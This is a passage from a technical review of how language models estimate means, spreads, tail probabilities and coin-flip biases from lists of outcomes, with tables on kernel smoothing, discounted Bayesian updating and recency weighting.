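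That seems right for likelihood, where GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve anyway. The uncertainty result is harder to interpret, because the score treats the prior sample size as the correct measure of certainty, and that doesn't always match the spread of the numbers. With a mode of 0.05 and a sample size of 50, the standard deviation is about 0.035. With a mode of 0.45 and a sample size of 150, it is about 0.041. Rating the second set as less certain is therefore reasonable, but it lowers a model's score. When variance was the standard instead, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The models are still poor at this, but less so than the original scores imply. The inputs were also 100 estimates of a probability rather than 100 outcomes that did or didn't happen, so the models had nothing to count. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that providing counts helps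 when models would otherwise have to count outcomes themselves.

Generating new outcomes is a third task where good counts aren't enough. Pournemat and colleagues gave models counts and asked for seven new observations per possible outcome in a single response. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the target proportions more closely than Python's random number generator did. This suggests the models weren't sampling randomly, because truly random samples deviate from their target by chance.

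The generated observations were not independent. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when neighbouring values are unrelated and near 0 when each value is close to the one before. It was 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the highest of the six models' values was 0.64, for GPT-4o-mini. Every model also failed a second check, which measured how varied the transitions from one outcome to the next were. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning suggests a possible cause. It includes a plan to repeat each outcome according to its count and then shuffle the list, but also a statement that the model had no way to shuffle.

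This matters if someone uses such a list to simulate a risk. If the loss has a 1% chance, a model that reproduces the proportions exactly puts exactly one loss in every simulated run of 100 outcomes. In reality, 37% of runs have no loss and 26% have two or more. The simulation gets the average right but leaves out almost all of the variation between runs, including the bad runs that a risk estimate should cover.

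Asking for one outcome at a time makes the draws separate, but their proportions are then wrong, as the previous section described for GPT-4o. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same failure in stronger models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier draws before each new one, it drew the digits 0 to 9 roughly evenly but tended to avoid digits it had recently used. When it saw only its last draw, the sequence alternated strongly. They also found that strong models can convert random numbers supplied from outside into draws from a target distribution, so the models lack a source of randomness.

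## How well do models recover the mean, spread and tails of numerical outcomes?

Delivery times, temperatures and trading returns can take so many values that most appear once or never in a list of a few hundred outcomes, so counting each value helps little. A model has to estimate the likelihood of values between and beyond those listed. Open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 learned simple distribution shapes well from 200 numbers, at least when experimenters read the estimate from token probabilities. There is less evidence about the means and medians that models state directly, and the least about tails.

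### Reading a distribution digit by digit

A model writes a number one digit at a time, so its token probabilities define a full distribution over the next number. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, introduced an algorithm called Hierarchy-PDF to extract it. (PDF stands for probability density function, a curve showing how densely probability covers a range of values.) For outcomes from 00 to 99, the steps are:

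1. Give the model the list and nothing else, such as "61, 42, 59, 81, 32,", ending with a comma.
2. Read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 as the next token, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the ten so that they add up to 1. Each digit stands for a bin of ten values, so a first digit of 6 covers 60 to 69.
3. Append each possible first digit in turn and read the probabilities of the second digit.
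4. Multiply the two. If 6 has a probability of 0.30 as the first digit, and 1 has a probability of 0.20 after a 6, the next outcome is 61 with probability 0.06.

This gives 100 probabilities, p(0) to p(99), which are enough to calculate the mean and variance. Adding up p(x) above a threshold gives a tail probability, or exceedance probability. A running total starting at p(0) gives the quantiles. For example, the 95% quantile is the first value at which the total reaches 0.95.

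Each extra digit multiplies the number of passes through the model by ten. A three-digit number takes up to 100 passes, so reading the forecast at each of 1,000 steps would take up to 100,000. Liu and colleagues reduce this by storing the computation that the passes share and by refining only the bins near the peak. The second shortcut makes the tails less precise, because the total probability in an unrefined bin is known but its spread within the bin is not. On a scale from 000 to 999, if the 900–999 bin were left unrefined, the chance of exceeding 899 would still be exact, but the chance of exceeding 950 would be a guess.

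Numbers of different lengths need extra care because 12 is also the beginning of 120 and 1,200. Liu and colleagues rescale the data so that every number has the same number of digits. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) instead put a marker after every number and include the marker's probability, which separates 12 from 120. They used six open-weight models to fit curves and make forecasts, and showed that Llama 3 70B could predict a two-peaked distribution after seeing two-peaked data. Mixtral 8x7B's errors grew when the values covered a wider range or included negative numbers. A list that mixes +1 with −200 has both a wide range and a negative number, so it is probably harder than the two-digit lists in most of these experiments.

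Another method is to draw many numbers from the model and summarise them. Requeima and colleagues usually drew 50 per prediction and took the median and a 95% interval. Fifty draws are enough to estimate the centre of a distribution, but 61% of the time they will miss a loss that has a 1% probability. The digit probabilities are much more useful for estimating tails.

### Learning a shape from 200 numbers

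*Density Estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed study of how a model's estimate of a distribution changes as the list of samples grows. The researchers gave each model up to 200 independent two-digit numbers drawn from a known distribution, with no instructions. They tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, and Mistral 7B.

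With almost no data, the model's estimate was nearly flat from 0 to 99, which is a reasonable prior. As the model saw more numbers, the estimate moved towards the true distribution. For both wide and narrow normal (Gaussian) targets, LLaMA-2 13B's estimate came close within 200 numbers. For a wide uniform target, the estimate first approached the nearest normal curve, stayed close to it for a while, and only slowly became flat. This deviation was smaller for a narrow uniform target. Gemma's and Mistral's estimates changed in similar ways, even though different companies had developed the models independently.

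LLaMA-2's prompt could have held about 1,365 of these numbers, but Liu and colleagues stopped at 200 because accuracy typically levelled off there. An ideal estimator would have kept improving, because the standard error of the mean falls from 7% of the standard deviation after 200 outcomes to 2.7% after 1,365. The plateau therefore suggests that errors in how these models process the numbers, not a lack of data, limit their accuracy on longer lists.

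The measured accuracy of the estimates depends on the score used, the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Its square is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all values, where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. For the gamble with a 1% chance of loss, the distance is 0.071 for an estimate that rules the loss out and 0.089 for an estimate of 5%. The Hellinger distance therefore has the same weakness with rare outcomes as total variation distance, because the estimate that rules out the loss gets the better score.

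The earlier experiments on time series test the spread more directly. In one, each new value came from adding a little noise to the current value and then applying a formula called the logistic map. The formula almost cancels the noise when the current value is 0.5 and roughly triples it when the value is 0.1, so the correct standard deviation changes at every step. Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA 13B's predicted standard deviation followed these changes. It also followed the correct pattern for a simulated stock price, whose typical movement is proportional to its level.

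Liu and colleagues also checked the shape of the forecasts using kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one, and outcomes far from the mean raise it a lot. For a random walk with normal steps, the kurtosis of the model's forecasts approached 3 as the series grew. These are good results for a model given only the numbers, but each forecast depended on the latest value, so the results don't show how well the model would pool a list of independent outcomes. Accuracy on the random walk and the stock price also stopped improving after about 100 steps, which they attribute to these series continually moving into new ranges.

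### The kernel account

Liu and colleagues explain the density results by comparing the models with a standard statistical method, kernel density estimation. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on every observed outcome and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(nh)) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the outcomes, K is the shape of the bump, and h is its width. A wide bump smooths over gaps between outcomes but also blurs real detail. Under the usual criterion, the best width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so going from 20 outcomes to 200 narrows the bumps by only 37%.

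The method explains why LLaMA-2's estimate looked normal before it looked flat. Smoothing a uniform distribution rounds off its edges. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and the bumps are normal with a width of 10, the kurtosis of the estimate is 2.7, close to the normal value of 3. With a width of 5 it is 2.2, and it approaches the uniform value of 1.8 as the bumps get narrower. An estimate that starts with wide bumps and narrows them should therefore go from nearly normal to flat.

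Liu and colleagues tested the idea further by fitting a kernel with two adjustable parameters, a width h and a shape s, to the model's estimate at every list length. The kernel's height is proportional to exp(−|bu|^s), where u is the distance from the outcome divided by h. The constant b keeps the variance of u at 1, so h is the kernel's standard deviation. An s of 2 gives a normal curve, and an s of 1 gives a sharper peak with longer tails.

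For LLaMA-2 13B on a narrow normal target, the fitted width shrank much faster than n^(−1/5). The shape parameter rose from about 0.1 to about 1, although its value became increasingly uncertain after about 20 outcomes. At a shape of 0.1, half the weight of the bump around each outcome lies within 0.0014 widths of it, and the rest spreads very far. On a scale from 0 to 99, this is a spike on each number already seen, plus a broad background. With more data, the bumps came to resemble ordinary smoothing.

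The kernel matched LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral closely, though not perfectly, and it also worked for LLaMA-2 on randomly generated shapes. This is informative because the kernel does not fit every estimation method. Liu and colleagues could not fit it well to a Bayesian histogram, which starts with one imaginary outcome in each of the 100 bins. The kernel still only describes the models' behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention circuits known to raise the probability of exact repeats might also raise that of nearby values, but they did not look for such circuits inside the models.

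The account also doesn't imply that the models are better than ordinary statistical methods. LLaMA-2 beat a kernel estimate on narrow targets when the estimate's starting width was fixed and poorly chosen. When Liu and colleagues set the width from the data with Silverman's rule, a common rule of thumb, the kernel estimate converged as fast as LLaMA-2 13B or faster.

### What smoothing does to the spread and the tails

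Drawing a value from a kernel estimate is the same as picking one of the observed outcomes at random and adding independent noise in the shape of the kernel. A symmetric kernel has a mean of zero, so the estimate has the same mean as the list. Variances of independent quantities add, so

estimated variance = sample variance + h².

The spread is therefore always larger than in the list. If the list has a standard deviation of 10 and the kernel width is 5, the standard deviation becomes √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2.

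A 12% increase has a much larger effect on the chance of rare outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are normal with a mean of 0 and the list is long enough to match that distribution closely. The table compares the true chance of exceeding three thresholds with two kernel estimates, both of width 5. The exponential kernel has a shape parameter of 1, which is at the end of the range fitted to LLaMA-2.

| Threshold | True chance | Normal kernel | Exponential kernel |
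|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 2.28% | 3.68% | 3.68% |
| +30 | 0.135% | 0.365% | 0.418% |
| +40 | 0.003% | 0.017% | 0.032% |

Smoothing almost triples the chance at +30. At +40, it multiplies the chance by five with a normal kernel and by ten with an exponential one, although both estimates have the same standard deviation. A model can therefore have a nearly correct spread and still give very inaccurate probabilities for extreme outcomes.

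Some of this widening is justified when the list is short, because the true mean and variance are still uncertain after only 20 outcomes. For n outcomes from a normal distribution, with a standard prior that favours no particular mean or scale, the variance of the exact Bayesian forecast is the list's variance multiplied by (n + 1)/(n − 3). If a list of 20 outcomes has a standard deviation of 10, the forecast's standard deviation is 11.1, almost the same as with a kernel of width 5. The forecast probability of exceeding +30 is about 0.5%, higher than either kernel estimate.

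With 200 outcomes, the exact forecast has a standard deviation of 10.1 and a 0.16% chance of exceeding +30. Silverman's rule would set the kernel width to about 3.1, which raises the standard deviation to 10.5 and the chance to 0.21%. LLaMA-2's fitted width shrank faster than such rules prescribe, so the model may have exaggerated the spread less on long lists. An experimenter who finds a model's spread too wide should compare it with the exact forecast for that list length before calling it a reading error.

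### Outcomes beyond the largest one in the list

Smoothing overstates the tails of a normal distribution. But it can badly understate heavy tails, where very large outcomes are rare but not negligible, because a kernel estimate puts almost no probability more than a few kernel widths beyond the most extreme observation.

Suppose losses are always at least 10 units, and the chance of a loss above x is (10/x)². In a list of 100 such losses, the largest will typically be around 100, because one loss in 100 exceeds that value. Suppose it is exactly 100 and the next largest is about 70. With a normal kernel of width 5, the estimated chance of a loss above 110 comes almost entirely from the bump on the largest loss. That bump holds 1% of the total probability, and 2.3% of the bump lies above 110, so the estimate is 0.023%. The true chance is 0.83%, 36 times as high. The estimated chance of a loss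 above 200 is practically zero, while the true chance is one in 400.

A list of 100 gains of +1 is an even harder case. All the bumps are centered on the same value, so the estimated standard deviation equals the kernel width, and a loss of 200 gets almost no probability. The kernel method doesn't account for losses missing from the list, although the calculations with unseen events showed that their rate could be as high as 3%. A language model could do better if the prompt explained what the numbers were, because it may have learned that such investments sometimes collapse.

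Liu and colleagues tested heavy tails using Student's t-distribution with its tail parameter at 0.1, 1 and 2. This distribution resembles a normal curve but has much more probability far from the centre, and at all three settings it has no finite variance. The estimates of LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral moved more erratically than with normal or uniform targets, but eventually came close to the true distribution. That is encouraging about the overall shape, but the test is limited because every outcome lies between 0 and 99. The models never had to assign a probability to a value ten times as large as any they had seen. Errors that far into the tail would also barely change the Hellinger distance.

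All of these results also depend on token probabilities from models more than two years old. Instruction tuning distorted token probabilities in the sampling experiments described earlier, so a current chat model's token probabilities might give a less faithful distribution, even as the numbers it states in its answers are more accurate.

### Asking for the mean or the median

Models get the average of a list wrong fairly often, even though it is a well-defined calculation. *LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, including finding the mean, median and mode of lists of 8, 16, 32 or 64 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Across all models, accuracy on these three statistical tasks averaged 64.7%, the lowest of four categories. The others were basic arithmetic (72.3%), counting odd or even numbers (77.9%), and finding the largest or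 smallest number (81.2%).

The 64.7% pools the three statistics and the four list lengths, so it doesn't show whether finding the mean gets harder as the list grows. Including the mode probably distorts the figure too. With 2,001 possible values, a random list of 8 numbers has no repeats 99% of the time, and a list of 64 has none about 36% of the time. By the benchmark's definition, every number in such a list is a mode, so the correct answer is the whole list, and copying it out has little to do with summarising data.

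Scores for individual models cover all 14 tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy, 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 79% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90% |

Training a model to reason at length did not always help. Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 and was less accurate. Its accuracy fell to 53% when Srivastava and colleagues capped its answers at 1,024 tokens. A 2026 revision of the study adds stronger models, including GPT-5, which scored 97%, and 99% with a calculator and code. The same tools raised Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 90%. Averaging a list of up to 64 numbers is probably close to solved for current models.

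Like the exact-count scores, these scores treat near misses as failures. Numbers spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000 have a standard deviation of about 577, so the mean of 64 of them has a standard error of 72. If a model's total for the 64 numbers is off by 100, its mean is off by only 1.6. The benchmark marks that answer wrong, but it estimates the underlying mean about as well as the exact average does.

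Taking the centre of a model's predicted distribution may work better than asking the model for a single number. Requeima and colleagues compared their distribution-based method with an earlier one that asks for a single number, using Llama 2 7B on 100 problems with 50 examples each. The average error was 0.84 for their method and 3.14 for the earlier one. But they also sorted the examples by distance from the point to predict, so the gain doesn't come from the distribution alone. They used the median as their point estimate, which would be a poor choice for a gamble with rare losses because it can ignore them, as with the outcomes +1, +1, +1, −200, +1, whose median is +1.

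### Percentiles and probabilities from a stated distribution

With a stated summary, the model has no list to process, but it still has to turn parameters into probabilities. Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, tested this step on models that are now historical. A typical question gave the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and asked for the percentile of a value, or the chance of falling between two values. There were 12 families of distributions, and the percentile questions had correct answers of 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 and 99. Average errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

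| Model | Percentiles | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Always answering 50% | 27.1 | 25.0 |

The last row shows how well a constant answer would do, calculated from the list of correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than that on percentiles and worse on probabilities. The two stronger models were clearly better on percentiles but only modestly better on probabilities.

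Error varied widely between distributions. The best percentile results had an average error of 0.5 points for uniform distributions and 2.3 for normal ones, while the worst family had an error of 28. Even an error of 2.3 points would be serious in the tail. If a model places the value at the true 99th percentile 2.3 points too low, it implies a 3.3% chance of exceeding that value instead of 1%. For power laws, which have very heavy tails, Paruchuri and colleagues report that the model often erred in the other direction, placing large values at too high a percentile and so underestimating the chance of even larger ones.

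A single worked example from the same distribution, such as a value with its correct percentile, cut the average percentile error by 59% and the probability error by 70%. The models also did better than they would have by copying the answer from the nearest example, so they were interpolating.

A simplifying assumption can also help. Paruchuri and colleagues asked about real data, such as daily step counts, rents and temperatures, and told the model to assume a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. GPT-4 Turbo's average error fell from 4.9 points to 3.2 on health data and from 15.2 to 4.9 on climate data. The assumption was often wrong but still useful, because many real distributions are roughly bell-shaped in the middle. It made the results worse for household income, which has a long upper tail. As with a kernel estimate, an assumption that works well at the 60th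 percentile can fail at the 99.9th.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a model's estimates of the variance, a quantile or an exceedance probability when it gets the same numbers as a list and as a summary. Variance comes closest to having this comparison, because the time-series experiments compare a model's predicted spread with the correct one. For exceedance probabilities beyond the range of the list, there isn't even a good test with one format alone.

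The best summary to give a model depends on the quantity it has to estimate. For the variance, a model given the standard deviation only has to square it, so counts of each value would make a fairer test. For quantiles and exceedances, a mean and standard deviation are not enough, and a short table of percentiles from the list would be better. A single worked example helped in Paruchuri's experiments, which suggests that even two or three well-chosen percentiles might help a model more than several hundred raw numbers. This would be easy to test directly.

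## How do estimates change as outcomes arrive, and do recent ones count too much?

When a risk is constant, a loss near the start of a list should count as much as one near the end. Many open-weight models instead give later outcomes more weight than earlier ones, which is called recency weighting. In the most careful measurement, from November 2026, a new coin flip counted roughly one to three times as much as an old one. Earlier tests imply that old flips lose influence much faster, but those tests used a coin whose bias changed halfway through, so it was correct to give recent flips some extra weight.

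### What models expect before the first outcome

Gupta and colleagues first measured the token probabilities that models assign to heads and tails when the prompt gives no information about the coin. They gave 50 different openings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", to small open-weight models including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly.

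For a coin, this lean is arbitrary, but for real quantities a model's starting belief can contain useful knowledge. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave models no data and asked them for a full probability distribution over quantities such as the average weight of US adults with a given set of medical conditions. They compared o4-mini's answers with estimates from five random samples. The model was closer to the truth 37% of the time for salaries, 51% for company finances and 74% for health statistics. Combining its starting belief with the five samples was more accurate than using the samples alone in about 70% of cases in each of the three domains. A starting belief worth about five samples makes a difference when the list of outcomes is short, but very little when it contains several hundred.

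A starting belief can do harm when the event is rare. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that probabilities stated by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models contradicted each other in a pattern that a pull towards 50% would explain. In the account they favour, the average answer is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β),

where θ is the underlying probability, N is a number of imagined samples, and β is the strength of a prior centred on one half. With N = 20 and β = 1, an underlying 1% becomes a stated 5.5%. The pull was weaker in the larger models, and all four are now old.

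### A stated bias against a list of flips

Gupta and colleagues next stated the bias in the prompt: "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The untuned base models gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever X was, so they were 50 to 70 points off for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when X was close to 0 or 100. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

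A list of flips worked better. Three flips were enough to improve the estimates considerably, and the error kept falling as the list grew, though some remained after 100 flips. Part of the remaining error is sampling error, because the share of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin differs from 50% by about four percentage points on average. Larger Pythia models were no better at using the list, and the largest was often worse. That may be specific to Pythia, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger pretrained models in five families update their beliefs about propositions more consistently.

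So here samples moved the models more than a summary did, the opposite of the result in the counting experiments. The size of such effects depends largely on how the experimenter measures the estimate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models a record of coin flips, the counts from such a record, or a rate reported by a source. They measured the token probability of heads as the next outcome and the number the model stated when asked about the coin. They express the results as slopes, where 1 means the estimate rises by ten percentage points when the proportion of heads rises by ten.

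In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability followed a record of 64 flips with a slope of 0.74 and a reported rate with a slope of only 0.01. The pattern reversed when Li and colleagues asked the model how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. The slope for the 64-flip record was then 0.02, while reported rates and counts changed the answer substantially. The stated estimates of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B also followed the record weakly, with slopes of 0.20 and 0.32. The difference was smaller when the three models were asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, with slopes of 0.43 to 0.66 for the record and 0.93 to 1.02 for its counts.

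This makes it harder to compare lists with summaries. Both need to be judged by the same measure, but the choice of measure can still determine which performs better. Gupta and colleagues used token probabilities, which favour the list in small models, but most people who ask a chatbot about a risk will read its stated answer.

### The discounted update

To see how estimates change from one flip to the next, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 flips. The coin landed heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the last 50. They compared each model's token probabilities with a version of the Beta–Bernoulli posterior that forgets. Let α be the current weight of heads and β the weight of tails. After each flip, the weights change as follows:

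α ← γα + 1[heads], β ← γβ + 1[tails].

The term 1[heads] equals 1 if the flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and 1[tails] works the same way. The estimated probability of heads is α/(α + β). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 nothing fades, and the update is the ordinary Bayesian one. Below 1, a flip's weight shrinks to γᵐ after m more flips, and the total weight approaches

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

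Gupta and colleagues fitted a γ to each model. The last two columns follow from the formula:

| Model | Fitted γ | Total weight, in flips | Share of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53% |
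| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69% |

They note that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. There are only three pairs to compare, though, and Mistral goes the other way.

They also conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most deviations come from poor priors. This fairly describes the models at the top of the table, but it overstates how closely those at the bottom follow Bayesian updates, since their estimates depend more on the latest flip than on everything before it.

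### A rare loss under discounting

Discounting does the most damage when an event is rare. Take the running example, with its 1% chance of losing 200 units, and suppose a model reads the outcomes with γ = 0.88. Let α now be the weight of losses and β the weight of gains. After a long run of gains, α is almost zero and β is about 1/0.12 = 8.33. A loss then raises α to 1 and reduces β to 0.88 × 8.33 = 7.33, so the estimated chance of a loss jumps to 1/8.33, or 12%. Each further gain multiplies this estimate by 0.88:

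| Gains since the loss | Estimated chance of a loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.93% |
| 25 | 0.49% |
| 50 | 0.02% |

Over a very long sequence the estimate averages 1%, which is correct, but at any given time it is rarely close to 1%. A risk-neutral chooser refuses the action while the estimate is above the break-even point of about 0.5%. It would therefore refuse for 25 outcomes after a loss, then accept until the next loss, even though the action loses on average. The chance that the last 25 outcomes contain no loss is 0.99²⁵, so it would accept about 78% of the time.

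A longer list does not fix this. Once the list is long enough for the old outcomes to have faded, the discounted estimate has the same standard error as a plain average of

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

outcomes. That is about 16 outcomes for γ = 0.88 and fewer than 3 for γ = 0.47. For a 1% event, 16 outcomes give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the probability itself. Discounting could also produce a plateau like the one in LLaMA-2's density estimates, which stopped improving within 200 numbers, although nobody has tested that explanation.

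### When forgetting is the right response

The coin's bias changed during the sequence, so the fitted values do not show that the models give earlier flips too little weight. By the end, heads and tails have come up about equally often, so an estimate that weights all flips equally is about 50%, while the true probability is 25%.

It is possible to work out roughly which γ suits this sequence best. Leaving aside the first few flips, the mean squared error over the 100 predictions is about

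0.1875 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) + 0.0025/(1 − γ²).

The first term is noise from relying on few flips, and the second is the delay in adapting after the switch. Their sum is smallest near γ = 0.89, where the typical error is about 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct have values between 0.88 and 0.91, so they discount old flips at almost the ideal rate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a value of 0.47, where the typical error is about 27 points, no better than if it never discounted old flips. The ideal rate is only known in hindsight, because the first 50 flips give no sign that a change is coming. During those flips, even a γ of 0.89 discards evidence too early.

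In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the test to a six-sided die whose favoured face changes and to normally distributed numbers whose mean jumps from 2 to −2. They fitted γ to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Every value was below 1, and the tuned models discounted earlier outcomes more. The discounted filter described the models well, and the gap between filter and model was typically under 13% of the total error.

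Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models update their estimates in a principled way. However, their tests also change halfway through, when the mean shifts by four standard deviations. After such a large jump, it is sensible to discard the old numbers. The good fit shows that the models adapt to change in an orderly way, but it doesn't show what they do when the risk stays the same.

Both groups examined whether attention causes the forgetting, and their results conflict. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's attention to a stretch of flips and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 in the same model between attention to past outcomes and the distance from the discounted filter. They measured it over successive steps of one growing list, and both quantities could drift as the list gets longer, so the correlation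 is weak evidence that attention controls the forgetting.

### A coin that does not change

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the coin the same. Their method depends on the difference between a model's estimate and how much a new outcome would change it. Under a uniform prior, one head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second to only 51%.

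They gave models a record of 64 flips, or its counts, and then 16 new flips labelled as coming from the same coin. By varying the proportions of heads in the old and new flips, they measured how strongly the final estimate depended on each. If a is the slope for the old proportion and S the slope for the new one, the record is worth

w = 16 × a/S

new flips. An ideal reader has w = 64, and a lower value means that new flips count too much. Dividing one slope by the other also cancels any general tendency to give answers too close to 50%.

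The results below are for the question about the next toss, answered without written reasoning:

| Model | Worth of 64 listed flips | Worth of the same flips as counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 27 | 25 |

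Every model gave the old list too little weight. A worth of 21 means that each new flip counted about three times as much as an old one, and a worth of 53 means 1.2 times as much. Larger models were not closer to the correct worth of 64. Most models also undervalued counts, but Qwen3.8 27B overvalued them and so changed its estimate too slowly. The wording of the question also mattered. When Qwen3.5 397B had to predict the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, it treated the counts as worth only 9 flips.

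Token probabilities showed stronger recency weighting than stated estimates in some models. In the token probabilities, 64 flips had only as much effect as 17 in Llama 3.1 8B and no more than 7 in Qwen3 8B. Discounting older flips with a γ of about 0.96 would produce the Llama result, whereas Gupta and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.47 to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that much of the rapid discounting in the earlier tests was a response to the changing coin.

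Written reasoning nearly removed the recency bias. Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They gave the 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67, whether the flips were listed or given as counts. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave counts 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. For a simple stream of coin flips, recency weighting is therefore mainly a problem when a model answers without working through the numbers.

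Li and colleagues propose that the models they studied keep no running count of the evidence and reconstruct its weight from the text each time they answer. To test this, they hid the first 48 of 64 flips from everything that came after the record. The last 16 flips stayed visible, and the model had processed them with access to the earlier ones. If those later positions had carried a running total, hiding the earlier flips should have changed little, but Llama 3.1 8B kept only 29% of the record's weight. This evidence is behavioural and doesn't show which parts of the network do the re-reading.

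### Layout and position

A discount factor weights outcomes only by age, but layout also matters. In the experiments above, the 16 new flips were on a separate line. Li and colleagues describe the new flips as all but ignored when they were written at the end of the original line instead. The slope of the token probability on the new flips was then zero in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.08 in Qwen3 8B and 0.18 in Qwen3.8 27B.

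That seems too harsh for Qwen3.8 27B. If all 80 flips counted equally, the slope would be 16/82, or about 0.20, so its response was close to correct. Llama 3.1 8B's estimate did not respond to the latest flips at all, which is the opposite of recency weighting. An estimator that discounts older flips with γ = 0.88 would have had a slope of 0.87. No single γ can describe a model that overweights new flips on their own line but does not respond to them at the end of an existing line.

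Splitting the flips across a conversation changes the estimate too. In a 2026 test, seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters had to predict coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The flips came either all in one message or over successive turns, and each request for a prediction also gave the running totals of heads and tails. The smallest Qwen model was sensitive to how many flips came in each turn:

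| Flips per turn | Average distance from the Bayesian estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

Always answering 50% would have given an error of roughly 18 points, so this model gained little from the evidence even at its best, although the prompt gave it the totals. The gap between the two formats shrank in larger models, and some of their updates matched the Bayesian ones. Whether models update in a broadly Bayesian way therefore depends on the model and on how the outcomes are presented.

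The latest item does not always have the most influence. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the prompts contained several copies of one token scattered among random tokens, with a final copy at the end. The models tended to predict a token that had followed one of the earlier copies. Which copy had the most influence depended on its position and on the model. This task tests retrieval, whereas an estimate has to combine all the outcomes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that models mostly follow the latest result when they make repeated choices and see the payoffs of their earlier decisions.

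### Exchangeability and the martingale test

A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. For example, a gain, a gain and a loss must be as probable as a loss, a gain and a gain. Outcomes with a constant but unknown risk are exchangeable. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, anyone whose predictions are exchangeable is predicting as if by Bayesian inference, with a prior over a constant risk.

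A list of 100 outcomes has far too many orderings to check. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability instead, called the martingale property. If Z₁ to Zₙ are the outcomes so far, it requires that

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

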